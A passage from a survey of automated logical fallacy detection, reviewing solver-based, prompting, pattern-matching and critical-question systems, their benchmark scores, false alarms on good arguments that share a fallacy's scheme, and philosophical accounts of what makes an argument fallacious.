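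The solver looks for a situation in which the formula is false. That requires everything in the brackets to be true and the conclusion to be false, so there must be a tall person who doesn't like cheese:

> ∃y(Tall(y) ∧ ¬Like(y))

where ¬ means "not". Suppose the only people are John and Jane, who are both tall. John likes and loves cheese, and Jane does neither. Everyone who likes cheese loves it and vice versa, and a tall person loves it, but Jane is a tall person who doesn't like it. The argument is therefore invalid, and NL2FOL labels it a fallacy. A language model then explains the counterexample in ordinary English.

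One piece of background knowledge is false, since many people like cheese without loving it. The error doesn't change the result here because removing a premise can't make an invalid argument valid. In another argument, a false premise could supply the missing step and lead the solver to classify a fallacy as valid.

The solver tests for deductive validity, which is a poor way to detect most informal fallacies. It would reject the reasonable argument about the bakery's lights and accept any argument that begs the question. It would also accept the argument about Annie if the system added that Annie is a girl, because the fault there is the false premise that all girls like Starbucks. It accepts an appeal to an expert only if the background knowledge includes a rule that this expert's statements are true. Such a rule would let a singer's medical advice pass, but without one the solver rejects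 even the cardiologist's. The hard part of judging these fallacies is deciding which background premises to accept, which the solver can't do.

The test results also show that NL2FOL depends heavily on background knowledge. Lalwani and colleagues mixed fallacies from LOGIC or LOGICCLIMATE with an equal number of valid examples from a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. In one valid example, two dogs are fighting in a field, and consequently they are outside. NL2FOL classified this as a fallacy because the system lacked the premise that a field is outdoors. When Lalwani and colleagues removed background knowledge, the system still found 94% of the climate fallacies, but it also flagged about 80% of the valid examples, for a precision of 0.54. They also reviewed 100 errors by the full system and traced 54 to missing or incorrect background knowledge.

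NL2FOL had an F1 of 0.78 on the LOGIC mixture when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the translation, while GPT-4o scored 0.96 when asked directly for a verdict. On the LOGICCLIMATE mixture, however, NL2FOL scored 0.80 and GPT-4o alone scored 0.58. Lalwani and colleagues take the climate result as evidence that their method adapts better to new texts, and suggest that GPT-4o may have seen LOGIC's quiz questions and answers in training.

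Some of the climate labels are doubtful, however, which may make GPT-4o look worse than it is. *ForEx* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes an item that reads "Barrie now works for the Climate Change Institute at Australian National University, Canberra." The official label is intentional fallacy, but 14 of the 15 models tested found no fallacy, and the sentence on its own doesn't argue for anything. The valid examples also look nothing like climate news, so the mixture can't show whether either method would accept a good argument about the climate as valid.

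### Prompting with counterarguments, explanations and goals

Large language models can name fallacies without further training if the prompt lists the options. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, add questions to the prompt, generated from the same kinds of extra text that Sourati and colleagues used. For the argument about Annie, the process runs as follows:

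1. A language model writes a counterargument, an explanation and a statement of the argument's goal. It gives the goal as making a generalisation about girls liking Starbucks.
2. It turns each of these into a question. The goal leads to a question about what the text reveals of the speaker's attitude towards girls and their preferences.
3. The system tries each question separately and records how confident the model is in its most likely fallacy label.
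4. It puts all three questions into a final prompt, along with their ranking by confidence, and asks for the fallacy type.

The confidence for a question Q is:

> conf(Q) = max<sub>l</sub> Σ log p(l | x, Q)

where x is the argument, l is a fallacy label, and the sum runs over the tokens in the label's name. A high value means that the model is sure of its answer after reading the question. It doesn't mean that the answer is right or that the question is a good one. Asking about the speaker's attitude towards girls, for instance, leads away from the simpler question of whether all girls do like Starbucks.

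Jeong and colleagues tested the method on five datasets. With GPT-4, it raised macro-F1 from 0.28 to 0.37 on LOGIC and from 0.50 to 0.83 on Argotario, but only from 0.19 to 0.20 on a set of propaganda techniques. On a set about Covid-19, macro-F1 rose from 0.25 to 0.76, but the test probably had only 14 items, since every accuracy figure they report for that set is a multiple of one fourteenth. If so, the improvement was from 5 correct answers to 12.

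It is unclear which kind of extra text helps most. Jeong and colleagues got their best results overall from questions based on explanations and their worst from questions based on counterarguments, but Sourati and colleagues' ELECTRA system did best with counterarguments.

Newer models have largely surpassed these results on LOGIC. GPT-4 with ranked questions named 49% of the fallacies correctly, nine percentage points more than without them. GPT-4o got 62.7% when Papadopulos and colleagues gave it only the list of types. Changing the model therefore raised the score more than adding ranked questions did.

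### Patterns extracted by a language model

Papadopulos and colleagues returned to Jin's idea of matching an argument to a logical form, but had language models derive the forms from examples. Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, explained why each training example in LOGIC deserved its label. Then o4-mini, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, read the examples and explanations for each fallacy type and extracted three to six patterns. The patterns keep some of the wording that masking would remove. One pattern for red herring describes an argument that turns from the original issue to an irrelevant topic.

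Having several patterns also helps when a label covers more than one fallacy. LOGIC's intentional fallacy class includes "no true Scotsman", in which someone protects a claim about a group by denying that a counterexample belongs to it. It also includes arguing that a claim must be true because nobody has disproved it, which has a quite different structure. The automatic procedure missed some of these fallacies, so Papadopulos and colleagues collected examples of them by hand and ran the procedure again.

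GPT-4o did best when it first picked the pattern closest to the argument and then named the fallacy. This raised its accuracy on LOGIC from 62.7% to 73.5%, compared with 65.4% using the logical forms from the website. o4-mini had the best overall result, 74.2%, when given the patterns, the most similar training example of each type, and explanations of those examples.

Much of the improvement doesn't require patterns. GPT-4o reached 71.3% when given only the most similar example of each type. It reached 71.2% when Papadopulos and colleagues instead chose the examples by comparing Jin's masked sentences, hoping to find arguments with the same structure.

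Patterns are less useful for fallacies that depend on meaning. Across the models, performance was about 22% lower for types such as red herring and equivocation than for types with a clearer structure, and GPT-4.1 mini detected no equivocations.

Some answers scored as wrong are reasonable readings of the argument. In one example, a doctor defends a treatment by saying that it has long been standard practice in the department and the results have been satisfactory. The official label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini's first choice was a pattern for ad populum, an appeal to what many people do or believe. When Papadopulos and colleagues asked o4-mini for its five closest patterns, the first matched the official label 66.7% of the time, and at least one of the five matched it 88.5% of the time. A person reviewing the output might learn more from all five patterns than from the first alone.

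Results vary on other datasets. LOGIC's patterns raised o4-mini's accuracy on Reddit comments from 82.8% to 84.7%, a difference of about two comments in a test set of 105. On the presidential debates, they lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 65.5%, while showing the model similar debate passages raised it to 81.7%. Over 60% of the debate test set consists of appeals to emotion, and examples with similar wording may be particularly useful for detecting them.

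### Formal verification of explanations

ForEx, a framework proposed by Huang and colleagues, checks the model's explanation of its label, whereas the systems described so far analyze the argument itself. The model names up to three fallacies in a statement and gives a reason for each. ForEx then translates each reason into Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the check fails, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, reads the error message and revises the code, up to four times. On average, 37% of the proofs passed without revision and 99% passed after four rounds.

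An example from Huang and colleagues shows why the pass rate is high. The model labels the statement "There's very strange things going on on planet Earth right now" a faulty generalisation. Its proof assumes that the evidence is vague, that the claim lacks specificity, and that it draws a broad conclusion. It also assumes a rule that any claim meeting these conditions is a faulty generalisation, so the label follows. Lean would also accept a rule that any statement mentioning planet Earth is a faulty generalisation. It checks only that the label follows from the assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge, and the model supplied those assumptions itself.

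One study tested 15 models on 107 statements from LOGICCLIMATE. For most models, over 90% of the labels came with a proof that passed, but only about 20% matched the official labels. GPT-5 matched on 53 of its 290 labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 54 of its 227. The match rate understates how well the models did, because they could give several labels per statement while 72% of the statements had only one official label, so many of the models' labels could not match.

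The missing context probably lowers the figure too. All 15 models labelled a passage about falling air pollution in the US as a faulty generalisation, but the official label was ad hominem. Nothing in the passage attacks anyone, so the annotators may have been responding to the rest of the article.

### Finding the scheme, then asking its questions

*An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) describes a system built on Walton's schemes. One model picks the most probable scheme for the argument. The system then looks up that scheme's critical questions, and a second model answers each one yes or no, using outside information if any is provided. If any question lacks a satisfactory answer, the system marks the argument as potential misinformation and gives that question as the explanation.

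In their example, the argument is that gun owners should have to pass a background check and receive training because drivers need a licence. The first model identifies this as an argument from analogy, which comes with three questions: whether differences between the cases undermine the comparison (yes), whether the claim is true of driving (yes), and whether it is false in another similar case (no). The first answer counts against the argument, so the system flags the argument and gives the difference between driving a car and owning a gun as the reason.

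This gives a reader much more information than the label "false analogy" would, but it leaves out which difference matters and why. The rule for reaching a verdict is also strict. Any two cases differ somehow, so a model that readily treats differences as damaging would flag nearly every analogy.

To train the models, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence had an OpenAI model write arguments for and against 100 topics using 20 schemes, and kept the 3,566 arguments that experts judged to fit their schemes. The experts also answered 4,687 critical questions about arguments from ten of the schemes. Agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.65 on whether an argument fitted its scheme and 0.42 on the answers, so the second model, which was trained on the answers, learned from labels on which experts often disagreed.

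RoBERTa identified the schemes of the written arguments almost perfectly, with an F1 of 99.2 out of 100. On arguments from real broadcast debates, its F1 was only 1.0, below the 4.6 that random guessing scored on the written arguments. The written arguments state every premise in a standard order, while people usually leave some premises out. Merging the 20 schemes into eight groups and training on some of the debates raised the F1 on debate arguments to 44.8.

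The models had difficulty answering the questions even about the written arguments. The best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa with outside information, had an F1 of 73.9, compared with 62.5 for GPT-4 given the same information. When the correct answer was no, the models that Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence prompted without training answered yes 53% of the time. Some of the worst results were on questions about analogies, which need good outside information, and on a highly subjective question about arguments from example.

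Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence scored the two stages separately, but in use the errors would accumulate. A model that has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, with independent errors, will answer all three questions about an analogy correctly only 42% of the time. An error in the first stage also changes which questions the model must answer in the second. Lena Hart's endorsement, for example, would probably fail the questions for expert opinion but pass those for position to know.

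### Which scores can be compared

Naming the fallacy type in LOGIC is the fairest basis for comparing papers, since most of these systems have a score for it. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the model's score without the added method.

| System | Model | Labelled examples from LOGIC | Accuracy (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, masked words | ELECTRA | For training | 47.7 | 58.8 |
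| Sourati and colleagues, similar cases | ELECTRA | For training and retrieval | 60.2 → 66.4 | 59.9 → 65.7 (weighted) |
| Lei and Huang, trees | Llama-2 | For training | 69.4 → 74.2 | 63.1 → 69.6 |
| Jeong and colleagues, explanation question | RoBERTa | For training | 80 | 79 |
| Jeong and colleagues, ranked questions | GPT-4 | None | 40 → 49 | 28 → 37 |
| Papadopulos and colleagues, pattern matching | GPT-4o | For the patterns | 62.7 → 73.5 | 57.0 → 66.5 |
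| Papadopulos and colleagues, patterns and similar examples | o4-mini | For the patterns and in the prompt | 61.7 → 74.2 | 55.3 → 68.9 |

The test set has about 300 items, so an accuracy of 74% has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. The best systems of Lei and Huang and of Papadopulos and colleagues score about the same, although one fine-tunes a small model and the other prompts a much more capable one. Jeong and colleagues got the highest score by fine-tuning a RoBERTa model with one generated question attached to each argument. Lei and Huang's plain RoBERTa was 64.9% accurate, so adding the question may improve accuracy by 15 points. That is a very large effect for such a small addition, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

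A method's score can differ between papers even on the same data. Sourati and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 65.7 for their system, while Jeong and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 71 when they ran the same system's code. The two figures are not quite comparable because the averages weight the fallacy types differently.

Scores on climate texts are even less comparable. Sourati and colleagues scored 0.27 at naming 13 fallacy types in LOGICCLIMATE with a model trained only on quizzes. Jeong and colleagues scored as high as 0.74 on Alhindi's dataset, which has a different list of types, with a model trained on that dataset. Lei and Huang scored 81.8 and Lalwani and colleagues scored 80 at deciding whether a text is fallacious, but the two studies used very different non-fallacious examples.

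The models in these experiments are also older than the current ones. The newest tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and Huang and colleagues tested them on only 107 statements. More recent models may well score higher on LOGIC, but its questions and answers have been on quiz websites for years, so a high score could be partly due to memorization.

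## False alarms on good arguments

A classifier can learn to spot appeals to authority without learning what makes some of them bad. Suppose a test set contains ten fallacious appeals to authority and 90 other texts, none of which cites anybody. A program that flags every text citing a source would find all ten fallacies and raise no false alarms. It would also flag a patient's reasonable appeal to her cardiologist's advice, but the test set contains no arguments like that. The program recognises the argument scheme, but the test doesn't measure whether it can judge how well someone has used the scheme. Three studies suggest that real detectors have a milder form of the same problem.

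### Fourteen hand-built arguments

In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) wrote two arguments for each of seven schemes before building their system for answering critical questions. One argument answers the scheme's critical questions and the other fails at least one. For popular practice, the good argument is that black clothes are acceptable at a funeral because most people wear them. The fallacious one is that driving ten miles an hour over the speed limit is acceptable because most people do it. For attacks on character, the good argument uses a student's record of cheating in exams to cast doubt on his claim that someone else copied from him. The fallacious one uses a chief executive's drink-driving conviction from college to cast doubt on a sales report.

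RoBERTa, fine-tuned on Reddit comments and presidential debates, and GPT-4, with no extra training, classified the arguments. Each model did the task in two ways, first by labelling each argument as fallacious or not, and then by choosing among four fallacy types and "none".

| Model and task | Good arguments flagged (of 7) | Fallacies flagged (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fallacy or not | 5 | 6 |
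| RoBERTa, choosing a type | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4, fallacy or not | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-4, choosing a type | 5 | 7 |

RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 79.6 for deciding whether a text was fallacious when the test data came from the same sources as its training data. GPT-4 scored 51.1 on that data, not far above the 46.4 of random guessing. But on the same task, GPT-4 got 12 of the 14 new arguments right and RoBERTa got eight. The detector with the higher benchmark score was worse at telling good arguments from bad ones of the same scheme.

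GPT-4 raised more false alarms when it had to choose a fallacy type. One of the good arguments is that there is reason to believe humans are warming the planet because most climate scientists agree. GPT-4 labelled this an appeal to authority. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence count that as two errors, because the argument is not a fallacy and they wrote it as an argument from popular opinion. They attribute the label to the word "scientists". But the argument does rely on expertise, so GPT-4 named a plausible scheme and was wrong only to treat its use as a fallacy.

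The answer key is debatable in places. Another argument labelled good concludes that a car salesman's argument is not valid because he recommends a petrol car as more reliable but drives an electric one. His choice of car is a reason to trust him less, but it doesn't show that petrol cars are unreliable. One critical question for attacks on character is whether the arguer rejects a claim outright or only gives it less weight, and this arguer seems to fail it. GPT-4 flagged the argument in both tasks, perhaps correctly. Fourteen arguments are enough to show that detectors can confuse a scheme with its misuse, but far too few to estimate how often they do.

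### Training on pairs

A detector that treats "therefore" or "doctor" as a sign of a fallacy might improve if it were trained on good arguments containing the same words. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of similar arguments, one good and one fallacious. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that a man hasn't eaten in 12 hours. The conclusion is that he is probably hungry in the good argument, and that he must be a terrible guitar player in the fallacious one.

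Singh fine-tuned DeBERTa, another model for analysing text, on CoCoLoFa with and without the pairs. The test set had 150 good and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the good ones contained phrases such as "experts say" that might set off a false alarm.

| Training data | F1 on CoCoLoFa (%) | False-positive rate on the new set | Recall on the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa alone | 86.2 | 64.0% | 84.0% |
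| CoCoLoFa and three copies of each pair | 86.6 | 26.7% | 95.3% |

With the pairs, the detector raised fewer than half as many false alarms and caught more fallacies. For example, it no longer flagged the argument of someone who planned to go to the gym more often because studies show that exercise is good for the heart. Its results on CoCoLoFa's own test set barely changed.

It is less clear that the detector learned to judge reasoning. In Singh's printed examples, the fallacious versions tend to say something "must" be so, while the good ones say "probably" or simply state a cause, so a detector could improve by noticing overconfident wording. Many of the detector's remaining false alarms were on good uses of a scheme, such as objecting to a study because of who funded it, or warning of a slippery slope with evidence for each step. Singh also trained each version of the detector only once,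 on one architecture, so some of the improvement could be luck.

Singh ran the same test on two versions of Llama, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. When asked only whether an argument had a logical fallacy, the 70-billion-parameter version flagged 74.0% of the good arguments and the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 54.0%. More careful instructions lowered the rates to 18.7% and 9.3%. With those instructions and no extra training, the smaller model raised fewer false alarms than the detector trained on pairs.

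### What the benchmarks leave out

Singh and colleagues (September 2026) tried to find out why benchmarks weren't exposing these errors. Two annotators examined 183 items from the non-fallacious classes of four benchmarks. Only three of the items were scheme-matched negatives for any of the fallacies under study.

| Benchmark | Items examined | Scheme-matched | Other arguments | Not arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
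| CoCoLoFa | 30 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Reddit (Sahai and colleagues) | 30 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| MAFALDA | 63 | 1 | 29 | 33 |
| Argotario | 60 | 0 | 21 | 39 |

Much of the non-fallacious material in Argotario and MAFALDA is easy for a detector to classify correctly because it doesn't argue for anything. CoCoLoFa's is less demanding than it looks. Nearly all of it is real argument, but almost none of those arguments use a scheme that the detector has learned to associate with a fallacy. Such arguments are easily left out when nobody plans the non-fallacious class, because each fallacy type goes with one scheme, while a good argument can use any scheme in Walton's catalogue. Even a deliberate search by Singh and colleagues turned up few examples. They picked out 25 promising candidates, and the annotators accepted ten.

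### Matched and wrong-scheme arguments

Because real examples were scarce, Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write a good argument to match each fallacious comment. Each argument had the same conclusion and scheme as the comment, and roughly the same length and tone. They told the model to start afresh because an edited comment would have kept much of the old wording, and a detector might have flagged words left over from a known fallacy.

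A high flag rate on these arguments would still be hard to interpret. The detector might be prone to flagging machine-written prose, or it might make more errors on careful arguments. Gemini therefore wrote a second argument for each comment, also meant to be good and on the same topic, but built on the scheme of one of the other seven fallacy types. Singh and colleagues call these wrong-scheme negatives.

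Suppose the original fallacy is an appeal to authority that cites Lena Hart's endorsement of the four-day week. The matched version might instead cite a researcher who has studied working hours in councils. The wrong-scheme version might argue from popular practice, saying that most councils nearby already close on Fridays and residents have come to accept it. A detector that merely distrusts machine-written text should be no more likely to call the matched version an appeal to authority than the wrong-scheme version. A detector that recognises schemes will call the matched version an appeal to authority and the wrong-scheme version an appeal to the majority, even though both arguments are reasonable.

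A second language model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that did not follow the instructions. This left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments based on the CoCoLoFa dataset. Singh and colleagues then tested a ModernBERT model they had fine-tuned on the same dataset. It flagged 16.6% of CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments but 58.9% of the matched arguments.

ModernBERT gave the original fallacy's label to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. It gave 85.9% of the wrong-scheme arguments the label that goes with the scheme they use, and only 0.4% the original fallacy's label. General difficulty would not produce this pattern.

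The result also held for a second architecture, RoBERTa, and for a ModernBERT model trained only on Reddit comments. The Reddit model flagged 5.7% of Reddit's non-fallacious comments and 62.0% of matched arguments based on Reddit. Switching from news comments to an unfamiliar forum is therefore unlikely to explain its high rate on matched arguments.

The 40.9-point difference is an average over eight types of fallacy, and the effect ranged from about 11 points for appeal to nature to 73 points. On arguments based on Argotario, ModernBERT flagged 78.8% of the good appeals to authority but only three of 44 good generalisations from a sample.

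Singh and colleagues conclude that the detector has learned to recognise which scheme an argument uses, but not whether the argument uses it correctly. Their evidence supports the first claim well, with one qualification. Gemini's instructions for the two sets differed in more than the scheme, although the paper describes scheme as the only difference between the sets. For wrong-scheme arguments, Gemini had to avoid the original fallacy's typical language and check that a reader would recognise the new scheme. It did not have to make this check for the matched arguments. The wrong-scheme arguments may therefore be unusually easy to identify, and a detector could identify many of them from vocabulary alone.

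The second half is too strong. A detector that could not distinguish good uses of a scheme from bad ones would flag both equally often. ModernBERT let 41% of the matched arguments pass, which should be compared with the share of the original fallacies it let pass. ModernBERT tends to answer "none" when it misses a fallacy, which shows a weakness in detection, but a detector that recognised only the scheme would have given those comments their fallacy label. ModernBERT seems to rely heavily on the scheme but also to respond to other things.

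### Checks by people and on real comments

Few of the matched arguments appear to be subtle fallacies that the detector was right to flag. Three volunteers who didn't know its verdicts judged 72 matched arguments and accepted 67 (93.1%). ModernBERT flagged 30 of the 53 CoCoLoFa arguments that the volunteers had accepted (56.6%), so bad examples explain very little of the increase. The volunteers saw each argument's scheme and critical question, which probably made good answers easier to recognise. But each also caught six or seven of eight fallacies that Singh and colleagues had planted, so they weren't simply accepting everything.

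Three other volunteers accepted only 31 of 40 wrong-scheme arguments. ModernBERT flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme set, so some of its flags must have been correct. This has little effect on the comparison of labels, because an argument that misuses popular practice still isn't an appeal to authority.

The real comments provide a check that doesn't depend on Gemini. The ten accepted candidates and the three found by random sampling make 13 scheme-matched arguments that people wrote for other reasons. The detector flagged seven of them, compared with 21 of 110 other genuine arguments and five of 85 items that weren't arguments. Singh and colleagues could assign a definite scheme to six of the seven, and the detector chose the corresponding label for five of those six. The sixth cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the detector labeled it an appeal to the majority. GPT-4 had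 made the reverse mistake in 2023. Because there are only 13 arguments, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate is wide, from 29% to 77%.

### Language models and the yes-or-no question

A fine-tuned classifier might have learned this tendency from CoCoLoFa's lopsided training data. To test this, Singh and colleagues gave the same arguments to three general language models with no training on the benchmark: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B. Each model had to answer with one of the eight fallacy types or "none".

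| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own non-fallacious comments flagged | Matched arguments flagged | Extra use of the original fallacy's label on matched arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

The last column compares matched with wrong-scheme arguments. All three models were more likely to choose the label that fits the scheme, although Qwen flagged matched arguments hardly more often than ordinary comments. Sonnet 5, which Singh and colleagues describe as the most capable of the three, showed a smaller effect than Haiku 4.5. The models had to answer without first working through the argument, so these figures may understate their ability.

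The false-positive results reversed when the prompt asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, yes or no. Sonnet 5 then flagged matched arguments 7.7 points less often than CoCoLoFa's ordinary non-fallacious comments. The gap was 33.2 points for Haiku 4.5 and 25.6 points for Qwen.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a list of types pushes a model to commit to a label, and most ordinary comments don't fit any of the labels. Another possible reason is that a comment in the non-fallacious class can contain a fallacy that isn't among CoCoLoFa's eight, such as ad hominem. A model choosing from the list has no label for that fallacy, but a model answering yes or no can flag it, sometimes correctly. On either explanation, the list of types obscures some ability these models have to tell good arguments from poor ones.

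A model can still raise many false alarms without the list, as Singh's tests of Llama show. The 7.7 and 33.2 points are differences between two groups of arguments, and a model could flag far too many in both groups.

### Choosing good arguments that resemble fallacies

Singh and colleagues also ran their CoCoLoFa-trained detector on the 473 non-fallacious lookalikes from Touché's 2026 competition. It wrongly flagged 26.2% as fallacious, compared with 16.3% of the ordinary non-fallacious Reddit comments and 42.9% of the matched arguments based on Reddit. Choosing lookalikes made the test harder, but much less so than writing a direct counterpart to each fallacy. The comparison is loose because the sets cover different topics.

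In Touché's data, tidier machine-written prose on its own also adds little to the flag rate. The detector flagged 24.6% of the comments in their original form and 26.2% after a language model had rewritten them to include missing context.

One of the audit's results fits badly with the idea that scheme recognition causes most false alarms. When the detector flagged a Touché entry, it chose the fallacy that the entry supposedly resembled only 15.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking among eight types at random. Perhaps the organisers' judgements of resemblance don't correspond closely to Walton's schemes. Or many false alarms on ordinary comments may have some other cause, and Gemini's clear-cut arguments may make scheme recognition look more important than it usually is. The 13 real comments are evidence against this second explanation, but they are too few to settle the question.

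In the Touché (2026) competition results, detectors varied widely in how often they flagged good arguments. The winning system that used only the comments with their context restored flagged 78.3% of the fallacies and 16.9% of the good arguments. The organisers' language-model baseline had nearly the same recall, at 77.4%, but it also flagged 77.1% of the good arguments. Its verdicts therefore gave almost no information about whether an argument was fallacious.

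Scores were much higher on the "enhanced" comments, which a language model had rewritten with knowledge of the labels. A simple classifier that weighs individual words and phrases found 88.7% of the fallacies there and flagged only 11.9% of the good arguments. It beat every system that worked without the enhanced text. The rewriting had evidently revealed the labels through word choice, so a system can score well on this version without judging the reasoning.

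### How often a flag would be right

Singh and colleagues have released their arguments as a test set called Scheme Foils, which includes the 1,393 based on CoCoLoFa and another 776 based on Reddit. Developers can run an existing detector on the matched arguments and compare its false-positive rate with the published one. They can then use the wrong-scheme arguments to check whether any increase is specific to the scheme. Scheme Foils covers only eight fallacy types, and about 7% of its matched arguments are probably not good ones. Singh and colleagues haven't tested whether adding such arguments to a detector's training data would reduce false alarms.

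They also warn against reading 58.9% as the rate at which a detector would raise false alarms in use. The figure depends on how Gemini writes as well as on the detector. Every argument in the set was meant to be a hard case, whereas a user would meet hard and easy arguments in unknown proportions.

The figure can still show how much the mixture matters. Assume that 20% of the arguments a detector checks are fallacious and that it catches 80% of those. Neither number comes from the study. Out of 1,000 arguments, 200 are fallacious and the detector flags 160 of them. With a false-positive rate of 16.6%, it also flags about 133 of the 800 good arguments, so about 55% of its 293 flags are correct. With a rate of 58.9%, it flags about 471 good arguments, and only about 25% of its flags are correct.

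In general, if *p* is the share of arguments that are fallacious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

> precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The 25% figure is for an extreme case in which every good argument uses the scheme of a fallacy on the detector's list. If only a quarter did, and the detector flagged the rest as often as CoCoLoFa's ordinary comments, the false-positive rate would be 0.75 × 16.6% + 0.25 × 58.9%, or about 27.2%. The table keeps recall at 80% and varies the other two assumptions.

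| Share of arguments that are fallacious | No good arguments scheme-matched (*f* = 16.6%) | A quarter scheme-matched (*f* = 27.2%) | All scheme-matched (*f* = 58.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% of flags right | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 55% | 42% | 25% |
| 50% | 83% | 75% | 58% |

Annotators found fallacies in about a tenth of the sentences in the 2024 presidential debates, which would correspond to the top row. At that base rate, most flags would be wrong even with the false-positive rate that the benchmark reports.

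## What a fallacy charge shows and what a critique adds

When a detector correctly flags an argument as fallacious, it still isn't obvious what the reader has learned. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what a fallacy charge has to establish, and some think people should stop making such charges. If they are right, a writer would learn very little even from a detector with no false alarms.

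### What makes an argument a fallacy

Much of the modern debate goes back to Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970). Hamblin called the typical textbook chapter "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined" (quoted in *Informal Logic*, a 1998 survey of the field). He complained that textbook writers handed down the same puns and anecdotes with hardly any connection to modern logic, and he claimed that the tradition had centred on validity. Hinton and Wagemans (2025), in *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, credit Hans Hansen with disproving the claim about validity in 2002 by showing how varied earlier views were. The complaint about textbooks is harder to dismiss, because students can learn from a list what to call an error without learning what makes it one. Benchmarks have a similar weakness; Helwe and colleagues, for example, got their 23 types largely by merging earlier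 lists.

Walton explained a fallacy as a way of arguing that would be legitimate in one kind of dialogue but obstructs the purpose of the dialogue in which it is used. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed an approach called pragma-dialectics, measure arguments against a single ideal instead. In their "critical discussion", two parties try to settle a difference of opinion by testing whether a standpoint is acceptable. They must follow rules, such as defending a standpoint when someone challenges it, and any breach is a fallacy. *Argument schemes*, a paper on extending the approach, explains that the parties offer an informal justification of a standpoint rather than a proof.

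Pragma-dialecticians and Walton can reach different verdicts on the same move. Hinton and Wagemans give the example of evading the burden of proof, which pragma-dialecticians always consider a fallacy. Walton considers it a fallacy in a scientific discussion but thinks it may be reasonable in some legal settings, where the parties have different goals.

On either account, a critic has to know what the speakers are trying to do. This is awkward for benchmarks that use presidential debates. Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, point out that the candidates are trying to win over the audience, not resolve their disagreement. Under the rules of a critical discussion, most of what they say would count as fallacious, even though it suits the purpose of the event. A voter can still object to a candidate's bad causal argument. But an annotator who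 labels a line in a debate "appeal to emotion" has chosen a standard the speaker may not have been trying to meet.

### How strong is an argument from ignorance?

Rules of discussion also can't explain why one argument is better than another when both break the same rule or neither breaks any. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, make this objection using arguments from ignorance, which textbooks list as a fallacy. One person argues that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't, and another that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The ghost argument is hopeless, but the drug argument may be quite good if people have looked for side effects.

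Hahn and colleagues explain the difference with probability. Evidence supports a conclusion if it is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Bayes' theorem combines these two likelihoods with the prior probability, which is how probable the conclusion was before the evidence.

Take a drug with a prior probability of 0.5 of being safe. A safe drug passes a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 30% of the time. If the drug passes, then:

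> P(safe | pass) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.475 ÷ 0.625 = 0.76

Now suppose that the test is bad at finding harm, so that an unsafe drug passes 90% of the time:

> P(safe | pass) = 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.45) = 0.51

Someone could defend the drug in the same words in both cases: "It passed the test and nobody found any side effects, so it is safe." This is a decent argument if the drug passed the better test, but it gives almost no reason to believe the conclusion if the drug passed the worse one. A reader can't tell from the wording which test it was.

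The prior matters too. If similar drugs have usually turned out to be dangerous, a reader might start with a probability of 0.1 that this one is safe. A pass on the better test then raises that only to 0.26, so the conclusion is still probably false even though the evidence is as good as before.

The same numbers show why people might be wary of negative evidence in general. When a drug fails the better test, the probability that it is unsafe is (0.70 × 0.5) ÷ (0.70 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or 0.93. A bad result is therefore stronger evidence of harm than a good result is of safety. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) say in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that this holds for many clinical and psychological tests. They attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to the lack of any good way to detect ghosts and the low prior probability that ghosts exist.

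They treat slippery slope arguments similarly, but also consider how much the feared outcome matters. A warning that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use is more forceful than a warning that it will increase listening to reggae, even if both outcomes are equally likely.

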